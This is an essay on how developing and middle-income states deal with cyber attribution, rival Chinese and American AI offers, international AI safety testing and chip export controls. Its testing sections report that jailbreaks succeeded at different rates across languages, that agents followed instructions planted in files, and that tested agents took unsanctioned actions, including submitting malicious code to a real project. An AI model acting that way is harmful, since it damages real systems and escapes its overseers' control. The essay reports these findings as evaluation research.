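A government can usually tell that its systems have stopped working, but identifying who is responsible may take intelligence from other countries' networks, which few states can collect. In July 2022 a cyber attack disrupted Albania's online public services. Microsoft investigated at the government's request, the FBI helped, and in September Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran over the attack. Albania, an upper-middle-income country and NATO member, took one of the most serious steps in diplomacy largely on the basis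 of what American investigators told it.

A state that relies on a major power for evidence about cyberattacks can either trust that ally or say nothing in public. The ally also decides what to share, so it can help the state accuse Iran but withhold evidence that would embarrass another of the ally's partners.

This may give Russia's treaty proposals some appeal. Pavlova and colleagues say the proposals would rule out accusations without proof, especially those used to justify sanctions. Such a rule could protect a small state from pressure to join an accusation it can't check, but it would also make it harder for that state to make its own accusations, since it would seldom have the proof. A paragraph in a draft of the 2025 UN cyber report would have suited it better. The paragraph suggested that states are responsible for groups acting for them from their own territory. A victim that could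 trace an attack to a country, but not to a particular ministry, might have used that wording. Negotiators removed the paragraph at China's demand.

### Whether aid buys votes

Pavlova and colleagues say Russia and China have long tied aid and trade to support for their view of the internet. They offer no data, and the cyber votes alone can't show whether the claim is true. In 2018, 2022 and 2023, 49 states voted for both camps' resolutions. A government that took money from both camps might well vote this way, but so might one that took money from neither and wanted both forums.

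Research on the wider UN is more informative. *Does US aid buy UN general assembly votes?* (2008), by Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele, covered 143 countries between 1973 and 2002. It found strong evidence that American aid bought votes, mainly when it came as grants or as money paid straight into a government's budget, but no similar pattern for the other G7 donors. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, found that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it sat on the Council, and by more in years of major diplomatic events. This shows that the United States pays more when a vote is worth more, but not that the money changed how the country voted.

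Open threats can fail. In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted against the United States over its recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions. The threat may have influenced some of the abstentions, but Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan, all large recipients of American aid, voted for the resolution, on a subject their own citizens cared about. Few citizens anywhere care about the wording of a cyber resolution, so aid could have more influence on how states vote on one.

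Costa Rica comes closest to a case where cyber aid changed a policy. In 2022 a Russian-speaking ransomware gang crippled its finance ministry. In March 2023 the United States promised $25 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences. That August the government barred suppliers from its 5G networks if their home country did not belong to the Budapest Convention, which ruled out Huawei. This sequence is consistent with a bargain, but the attack also gave Costa Rica its own reasons to be strict about suppliers, and it had joined the convention years before the money arrived.

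Mali's vote is similarly hard to attribute to dependence alone. Mali relied on Russia for military support when it voted against the French cyber resolution in 2023, but it had also quarrelled with France. Niger, which had also fallen out with France, voted the same way before any Russian troops had arrived. A better test would be a state that lost its outside funding while its other interests stayed the same. American funding cuts have put several governments in roughly that position, and the next contested cyber resolution may show whether they vote differently.

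Many states have taken technology from both the United States and China. E-International Relations points out that some rejected American warnings about the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE, partly because the United States and its closest intelligence partners also had a reputation for spying, including on foreign leaders.

### China's new organisation

China is now courting many of the same governments over AI. Its premier proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more signed at the end of that month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. These signatures came within about ten weeks of Basu writing, in May, that developing countries were not backing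 the new body.

Of the five countries analysts usually cite as swing states, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa signed, but India and Mexico did not. Kenya, Pakistan, Malaysia, Ethiopia and Senegal also signed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

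According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, members will be able to take decisions only when at least two-thirds of them are present. They will try for consensus, but if every effort to reach it fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. This is close to the rule Brazil won for the cybercrime talks. If 38 countries joined, 26 would have to attend, and if only those 26 voted, 18 votes could carry a decision. If all 38 voted, any 13 could block one.

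China therefore has no formal veto and could lose a vote. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the organisation and from funding, since the organisation may take money from governments, companies and individuals as well as members' annual contributions. Approving the agreement early could also give China influence, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two could meet and decide everything, including, presumably, the first rules of procedure. China became the first country to approve the agreement in November, when there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A signatory that waits to see how the organisation turns out may find that the early members have already decided how it works.

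WAICO covers only civilian AI. It will match members that need technology with those that supply it, train officials, and try to align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. Basu expects China to build agreement among friendly states in WAICO and then take it to the UN. This would resemble proposals to start with a few capable states, except that only one or two of WAICO's founders are especially capable.

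The offers that came with the launch are fairly modest. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. Divided evenly among the G77's 134 members, that is seven or eight places a year for each country. He also promised AI centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. A good storm warning may save more lives in Mozambique than any rule on frontier models, but it won't help the country examine those models.

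Xi offered the training to developing countries in general, not only to WAICO's members. If China keeps to that offer, a government loses little by staying out, and signing may show only that it wants the option of taking part later. Signing has also not stopped states from working with others. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the agreement in July, and in September they backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. The United States did not sign that call, so backing it hardly meant siding with Washington, but the three governments evidently did not think that joining China's organisation tied them to China's positions.

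### The American export programme

The United States is offering products instead of membership. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," said Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Basu quotes. Under a 2025 order by President Trump, groups of companies propose complete AI packages of chips, data, models, security and applications for particular sectors, such as health. The Commerce Department had received 78 proposals by July 2026, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

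In November the United States picked 33 groups for its AI export programme (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The programme is now called American SI Exports, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". A further round opened on 30 November for proposals that answer a specific demand abroad (Sina, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026). Such proposals may suit a government with specific needs better than a standard package would.

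The direct benefits go to the sellers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, American officials may promote a chosen package abroad, review its export licences first and refer it to federal lenders. These steps guarantee neither a licence nor a loan. The president's order also requires each package to comply with American export controls and rules on end users, so a buyer can expect limits on who may use the chips. The programme is for "allied and partner countries", and it is unclear how Washington will treat a country like Kenya or Indonesia that has also joined WAICO.

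It is also unclear how much the programme will do for poorer countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme to serve foreign policy, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Companies left to themselves will mostly pursue customers who can pay, so a hospital system in the Gulf would get American help while one in Senegal might have to rely on a cheaper Chinese supplier.

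Neither China's offer nor the United States' gives the recipient a say over frontier models. China's comes with a vote in an organisation, but the most capable Chinese developers answer to the Chinese government. The American programme has no forum. Neither Xi's promises nor the listed contents of an American package include help for governments to test the models they use.

### When rivalry helps and when it forces a choice

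Competition between China and the United States helps a smaller state most before it has bought anything. Suppose Belmora, an invented country, wants an AI system for its clinics. A Chinese company offers a cheap open model and a data centre, and an American group offers a better model with a subsidised loan. Belmora can ask both bidders for safety test results in its main language and for the right to move its data to another supplier. Once its clinics depend on one system, the other bidder's offer is worth much less, because switching would mean retraining staff and moving records.

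To bargain with major powers, a state must also have something they want. China seems to value signatures, and Dominica's adds as much to WAICO's total as Brazil's. The current American administration is less interested in support at the UN than in sales and keeping its chips away from Chinese companies, so Indonesia and Malaysia, with large markets or many data centres, have more to bargain with than Dominica. The American retreat from cyber training also reduces states' bargaining power, since a government can't play two donors off against each other when one has left.

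Rivalry between major powers doesn't help another state bargain for something that only one of them has. Kenya, for example, can't use a Chinese offer to obtain email records from California. China can supply AI chips, but none yet equal the best American designs, so a country that wants the fastest chips has to accept American terms.

A state has to choose between major powers when one makes excluding the other a condition of a deal. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Emirates gave up one supplier for access to another, but few governments have as much money or energy to offer in return.

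Washington now applies some of this pressure to whole countries. A rule from November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and threatens import restrictions and other penalties for any country that tolerates evasion (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had signed the WAICO agreement, but Singapore and Thailand had not, and the stated reason for the rule is the risk that chips will be diverted. Brazil can apparently stay in China's organisation and still buy American chips if it can show where they end up. To do that, it needs customs officers and inspectors who can trace chips through resellers and data centres. A poorer country without such staff may lose access even if it has never sided with China.

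## Whether states without frontier developers can take part in testing

A government that relies on foreign AI can test the models itself or trust what developers and other governments tell it. Kenya takes part in international tests, and India has a national institute for AI safety. But Kenya's testers seem to have tested only models that anyone could download or buy. To test the models with the most dangerous abilities, a government needs the developer's permission and, in 2026, sometimes the US government's.

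### What a test requires

To test whether a new model can break into a company's network, evaluators need access to it before its release, while the developer can still change it. They also need a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack might still be capable of attacking. Specialists then build a realistic network, run the model against it many times and review what it did. If the results are bad, someone needs the power to delay the release, restrict sales or at least refuse to buy.

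| Requirement | How a middle-income state could get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Granted | The developer decides, sometimes with the American government |
| Staff who know local languages and crimes | Alone | They already live there |
| Specialists in cyber attacks or biology | Mostly shared | They are scarce, and companies pay more |
| Compute | Alone for small open models, otherwise shared or granted | A closed model runs on computers the developer controls |
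| Secure facilities | Mostly shared | They are expensive to build and guard |
| Authority to act on results | Alone | It takes a law or a purchasing rule, not a laboratory |

Computing power is often a smaller obstacle to testing than it seems. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network, at a median cost of $168. India or Brazil could easily pay for thousands of these attempts. They would have more trouble finding people who can build such a network and getting OpenAI's permission to switch off the model's safeguards.

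Secure facilities matter because tests can go wrong. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK institute recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If that can happen at one of the best-resourced institutes in the world, a new laboratory with a poorly isolated network could cause the harm it was testing for.

Of the requirements for testing, governments most often neglect authority, which they can create without technical staff. Schwab and colleagues found that most evaluation bodies lack it and that binding evaluation duties for developers are rare. A parliament could change both. Even without a new law, a health ministry can decline to buy a chatbot that fails its tests.

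### From the Seoul statement to the present network

According to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, ten countries signed the Seoul statement with the European Union in May 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya did not sign, but it was a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when the network first met in San Francisco that November. Germany and Italy were not members, though the EU presumably represents them.

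The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. The United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network now concentrates on how to measure models and does not decide which ones are safe enough to release.

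The network has since produced two main documents. The first is a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing, which the American standards agency NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The second, the network's first full guide, followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as advice for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, bringing out a model's full abilities and recording what happened.

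Two papers by members of the network are directly relevant to states with little capacity. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of money or staff to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with a quick test that shows whether a longer one is worthwhile. On this advice, a ministry choosing a chatbot for clinics could skip the tests for bioweapons. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish as much as possible but to withhold sensitive details, such as test questions on weapons or ways to get around safeguards. That is sensible, but it may leave a government outside the network unable to repeat the most important tests.

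### Kenya's place

In February 2026 Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said that Kenya was the only member from the Global South. The list that UK AISI published in July has the same ten members, so nobody else had joined by then. Thigo was right only if the Global South excludes Singapore, which belongs to the G77 and which Cai and Guan count as part of the Global South. Either way, Kenya is the only African member and the only middle-income one.

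Kenya seems to have gained its seat through diplomacy. In March 2024, President William Ruto appointed Thigo to a post that, according to the policy journal InterMEDIA, no other African country had created before. Thigo represented Kenya at the San Francisco meeting eight months later (Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). Kenya's case counts against the view that a state must build technical capacity before a seat is worth having, because Kenya got the seat first and its testers gained experience through it.

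It is less clear what institution and staff support Kenya's seat in the network. Two of the network's joint test reports credit a "Kenya AISI", but *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, mentions no such institute. It describes a cabinet committee on AI that Kenya set up on 30 June 2026, and a draft policy that proposes a steering committee, a council and a secretariat. The contributor lists in the two test reports seem to be grouped by country. If so, Kenya supplied the same four people for both.

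Kenya doesn't appear to have published a budget for this work. Most of the money for AI research in the country comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). If testing were funded the same way, Kenyan evaluators could be examining the products of a company that helps pay their salaries.

### India and the regional groups

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. It divides the work among universities and other research centres, with the government coordinating them. The budget for the national AI programme, approved in 2024, allocated about 20 crore rupees ($2.4 million), or 0.2% of the total, to "safe and trusted AI". The British institute started as a task force with £100 million, roughly fifty times as much.

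India does not belong to the institutes' network, but it has used its position as a summit host to try to influence developers. Abhishek Singh, a senior official in its AI programme, said that developers had committed at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 to share data on how people use their models and to work on measuring performance in many languages. If the companies keep these promises, India will have changed their behaviour without relying on a law or a laboratory. However, the commitments are voluntary, and a developer can share usage data without letting anyone test a model.

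A separate group of researchers launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network, also called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, at the same summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists Digital Futures Lab, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras among its founders. The network plans to work on multilingual benchmarks, harms to women, government purchasing, evaluation methods and health information systems.

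Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own institutes soon, and that independent groups can notice problems that laboratory tests miss. She is probably right about both. But the network's founders are research groups, not governments, so they can't make a developer hand over a model, and they can't stop a ministry from buying one. The purchasing guidelines may be their most useful project, because a government could adopt them without testing anything itself.

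Other regional work is mostly about languages and training:

- In Africa, the Masakhane African Language Hub works on about 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes a reusable set of safety tests from a mobile industry body. A third of it is in Swahili and a fifth in Hausa.
- JKUAT, a Kenyan university, is a founding member of a UN-supported network for AI training that started in July 2026.
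- In Southeast Asia, Singapore's institute leads much of the international network's joint testing. ASEAN leaders also agreed in October 2025 to create a regional AI safety network.
- No Latin American government belongs to the institutes' network, so ITS Rio is the region's main link to this work.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, warned at the February launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. Small delegations had trouble keeping up with parallel UN cyber talks. Parallel testing networks could be harder to staff, because there are even fewer specialists who can evaluate a model in Hausa than diplomats available to attend talks.

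### Three joint tests

The institutes have run three joint tests that covered several languages.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General ability | Refusing harmful requests | AI agents: fraud and leaks of private data |
| Members taking part | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Nine, including Kenya | The same nine |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models |
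| Languages | 14, in one of three benchmarks | 10, including Swahili | 9, including Swahili and Hindi |
| Size | Three existing benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |

The three institutes in the first joint testing exercise, held in October and November 2024, mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Every member of the network except the United States is listed as a participant in the other two exercises.

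*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second test. The institutes translated harmful and harmless prompts from English, and Singapore put them to both models in all ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A third model marked the answers, and people at each institute then checked the marks in the languages they knew.

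On average, the human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English, and they failed most often against jailbreaks. Jailbreak results were especially poor in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, where only about half of the answers were acceptable for at least one model. In a separate Japanese run, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

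Both models protected private information less well in English than in some other languages, and the French results differed from the English ones by only about one percentage point on average. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points, depending on the type of harm. But the published report doesn't show which model produced which results, so a ministry in Nairobi can't use it to choose the safer one.

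The third test dealt with agents, which can use tools such as email or a payment system to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were openly malicious, and the agent was supposed to refuse them. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data or money. The rest were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as a request to post a list of messages that included a password.

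The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, 37% in Hindi and 35% in Swahili. With 312 results in each language, the gaps of three and five points from English could easily be due to chance. The scores also combine unsafe behavior with incompetence, since an agent could fail a harmless task just by misusing a tool. More worryingly, the weaker of the two agents refused none of the 29 malicious tasks in Swahili that involved private data.

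These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were well behind the frontier even when the second report came out, and newer models may handle Swahili much better. The tests are more useful for learning how to measure safety in different languages, which was their stated purpose.

### How English tests miss harm

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safeguards can fail in less common languages and when users mix languages or change script. Many Hindi speakers do both in everyday messages. A filter that looks for dangerous requests in English and in Hindi's own script might miss the same requests in Hindi typed with Latin letters.

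Translated tests also need reliable marking. Developers and institutes use models to mark answers because people are too slow to read them all. In the third joint test, the two automated markers disagreed with Kenya's human markers on about 40% of the Swahili tasks. They disagreed with human markers on 25% to 52% of the Hindi tasks, depending on the marker and the type of harm, compared with 10% to 34% in French. The automated markers were usually more lenient than the human ones, so an unsafe action in Hindi could get past both the model's safeguards and the test.

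The problem seems to be worse for agents than for chatbots. In the second test, which involved only written answers, the automated marker and the Kenyans disagreed on at most 5% of the Swahili answers. The marker still made some basic mistakes, such as failing to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Vij and colleagues also describe a Swahili reply in which a model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

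Detecting some harms requires local knowledge that no translation would supply. At the February launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman's waters breaking, which speakers of some African languages describe with words that literally mean "thrown away water". A health chatbot could therefore miss an emergency. A fraud test written in California may not mention M-Pesa, the mobile payment service that most Kenyans use.

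Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and the tools to go with them, for the third test. The test used them in all nine languages, and Singapore's translators replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money for the Hindi version. Kenya therefore changed the content of an international test, which is comparable to changing the text of a UN report. There is no sign yet that a developer has changed a model as a result.

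India took no part in the tests in Hindi, its most widely spoken language. Singapore marked the results because it had Hindi speakers and belonged to the network. The results may be just as good as if India had taken part, but Indian officials did not choose the tasks or decide what counted as harmful.

### Who lets evaluators in

The UK institute comes closest to having what a full test requires. In 2026 it tested powerful models from OpenAI and Anthropic with their cyber safeguards off and published its own reports. One report describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. British law does not require the companies to provide this access. They presumably provide it because they value the institute's expertise and because refusing might make such a law more likely.

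Private evaluators have recently gained deeper access in some respects. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff at METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

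OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

In all these cases the developer decides who gets access. Other governments can read what the evaluators publish, but they have no evident right to the unpublished material, which can matter. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October and agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low. But METR also saw examples that the public did not, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A Kenyan official with only the public evidence would have thought the monitoring was stronger than METR did.

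METR was also unsure that its methods would have detected a higher risk. So even very good access does not guarantee a reliable answer, and a government with such access would still need people who could interpret what they saw.

### Governments and the restricted cyber models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a version of Claude Mythos that was unusually good at finding security flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Britain's institute tested the model that month. The European Commission was told to seek American permission first, according to *Anthropic Mythos Model* on the trade website TeckNexus. The White House also opposed wider access, partly because it feared more users would leave too little computing power for the American government, according to the Japanese newspaper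 Nikkei, as cited in Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*.

Anthropic nevertheless expanded the programme in early June to about 150 more organisations in 15 more countries. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeats the 14 countries that the *Financial Times* had identified. Thirteen are high-income, and the other is India. The list does not include Kenya, Brazil or Indonesia. The new users included some public bodies, among them NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

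Officials said that fewer than ten Indian organisations had access to Mythos, mostly in cybersecurity, telecoms and finance, and that the government was trying to add more (MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026)). Those organisations could look for flaws in their own systems, which may help India more in the short run than a safety report would. But checking software for flaws does not test how the model responds when a criminal asks it for help in Hindi.

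Even this kind of access can disappear quickly. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order may not have affected the earlier model that the Indian organisations were using.

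Two weeks later the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) indicates that these partners were American. The UK institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, so Britain either kept its access or regained it within weeks. This suggests that years of cooperation with the developers and with Washington can help a state keep or regain access when it is restricted. India's large market and diplomatic weight had got it a few places in the programme, but not an official testing role like Britain's.

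### Seconded staff, pooled institutes and borrowed results

A state could send specialists to work at a better-equipped institute for a year or two. METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows that a developer will let outsiders work almost as employees if it trusts them. A Kenyan who had spent a year at the UK institute would know how to design a test and whom to call when something went wrong. However, some specialists would stay abroad, and others could suddenly lose access to the newest models, as a Kenyan on secondment to an American company or evaluator could have under the June order.

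Several states could instead share an institute. The joint tests already worked a little like this, since Singapore ran the models and wrote the instructions while other members translated prompts and marked answers. Kenya's share was manageable. If four people marked both agents' results on 156 tasks, each person had 78 results to read, though each result meant following an agent through several steps.

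Swahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so they could share one team and one set of tests. A shared team could also keep its specialists busy all year, which a single small country might struggle to do. But the governments would have to agree on where to base the team, who pays for it and who sees the results. Each would also need its own law or purchasing rule before a bad result had any effect. And a developer with no commercial reason to give Kenya early access may have little more reason to give it to all three.

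Recognising tests run by others is the cheapest option. Kenya could accept a report from the UK institute or METR as evidence that a model is safe enough for government use, and spend its own money testing what those reports leave out. The network's common methods should make this easier, because an official can compare two evaluations more confidently if both followed the same guide. Recognition would also help provide the "trusted evaluation" that the Finnish and Norwegian call promised to countries in all regions.

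The danger is that regulators accept foreign test reports automatically. A report may cover only English, or the developer may have removed the part that a Kenyan regulator most needed. A sensible rule would let the regulator rely on a foreign report only for the risks and languages it covers, and would require a separate Swahili test before a ministry buys the model. Kenyan evaluators could run that test on the version already on sale if the developer's terms of use allow it, so American limits on foreigners' access to unreleased models would not get in the way. They would find problems later than British evaluators do, and they could not see how the model behaves without its safeguards. But the developer would still lose a sale if the ministry refused to buy.

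## How controls on chips and computing power treat these states

The United States can refuse to sell the chips that AI models run on. No state had a comparable power in the cyber talks, because anyone who has a piece of malicious software can copy it, whereas AI chips are physical goods from very few suppliers. American rules on who may buy these chips affect middle-income states more directly than any UN text on AI.

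### Why compute can be controlled

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes earlier researchers who called compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips uses as much electricity as a town, so it is hard to hide. A supplier can refuse to ship chips, and a cloud company can close a customer's account within minutes. Officials can count the chips and add up their performance.

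The supply chain is highly concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American law covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil may still need an American export licence.

Control over chips is far from complete. Gomes cites an American case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for a serious AI company but a tiny share of world supply.

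### Where the chips are

The United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. A 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which Gomes summarises, counted the places where cloud companies rent computing power to the public. Only 39 countries had such a site, and only 30 had one with the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 of these GPU sites, and the rest of the world had 52.

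The study sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips good enough to train models, a "Compute South" with chips suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no GPUs for rent. About 160 UN members were in the desert. In Africa, the big American cloud companies had opened regions with GPUs only in South Africa. The count leaves out private and government machines, so a country in the desert may still have some GPUs at a university. Several countries have also added a lot of computing capacity since 2024.

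Malaysia, one of these states, has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But a chip's location is a poor guide to who benefits from it. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group.

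### From tiers to five named countries

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China and Iran could get hardly any. Nearly all other countries, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa, were in a middle tier, with a cap of about 50,000 leading chips per country up to 2027. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, and orders below about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards the cap.

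The official aim of the US export controls was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying destinations that accepted security conditions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 2025). In 2024, the United States had already begun to approve foreign data centres in advance if they met its standards (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export License Exception Expanded*).

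The middle tier also included Switzerland, Singapore and Poland, so the rule did not sort countries by income. It did favour companies from allied countries. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes a "universal" authorisation for data centre companies headquartered in a listed country, and a separate "national" one for others. An American company could have used the first to build in many countries, while an Indian company would have needed the second for each country it built in.

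The caps would have mattered to Malaysia and India, which planned very large data centres. They would probably never have affected Kenya, which was far below 50,000 chips.

The rule never took effect in practice. Exporters had 120 days from publication to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American partners and allies. Middle-income governments may have contributed to the decision, but Nvidia wanted the same outcome and had far better access to the White House.

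Under an older restriction that remains in force, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China have needed an American licence for advanced chips since November 2023, wherever they plan to use them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restated this requirement on 31 May 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese companies had been getting such chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia.

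American export controls did not cover rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), traces this gap to American legal opinions of 2009 and 2014, which held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company needed a licence to put 10,000 restricted chips in its own Malaysian subsidiary, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

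The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. Its separate licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries applies regardless of who the final customer is, unless the buyer has an American parent company. The table compares this rule with the January 2025 rule.

| Country | January 2025 rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | Middle tier, with a cap | Licence needed unless the buyer has an American parent |
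| Singapore | Middle tier, with a cap | The same |
| India, Kenya, South Africa | Middle tier, with a cap | Not among the five; licence needed for data centres with large Chinese customers |
| Norway, Japan | Top tier, no cap | Licence needed for data centres with large Chinese customers |
| China | Lowest tier | Licence needed |

Four of the five named countries are middle-income, but they are all places where companies want to build. Washington cites the risk of diversion, but The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the rule for never explaining why Brazil is on the list. The article suggests that the most likely reason is a large data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, planned by TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese.

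None of the five governments had a formal chance to object beforehand, because the Commerce Department used its power to act without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Brazil can submit comments until 19 January 2027, on the same terms as any company. The American and Chinese governments may have the most influence over the rule. Washington announced it days before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, and observers expected the two leaders to discuss the restrictions (C-Level Folha, 2026, *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips*).

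### A data centre with a Chinese customer

Suppose an invented Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and rents 500 of them to a firm in Singapore. Morrison Foerster's account of the rule suggests that the company would have to work through these questions:

1. Who ultimately owns the customer? If the Singapore firm's parent company is in China, it counts as Chinese.
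2. What is the customer doing? The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. Training a chatbot is not exempt.
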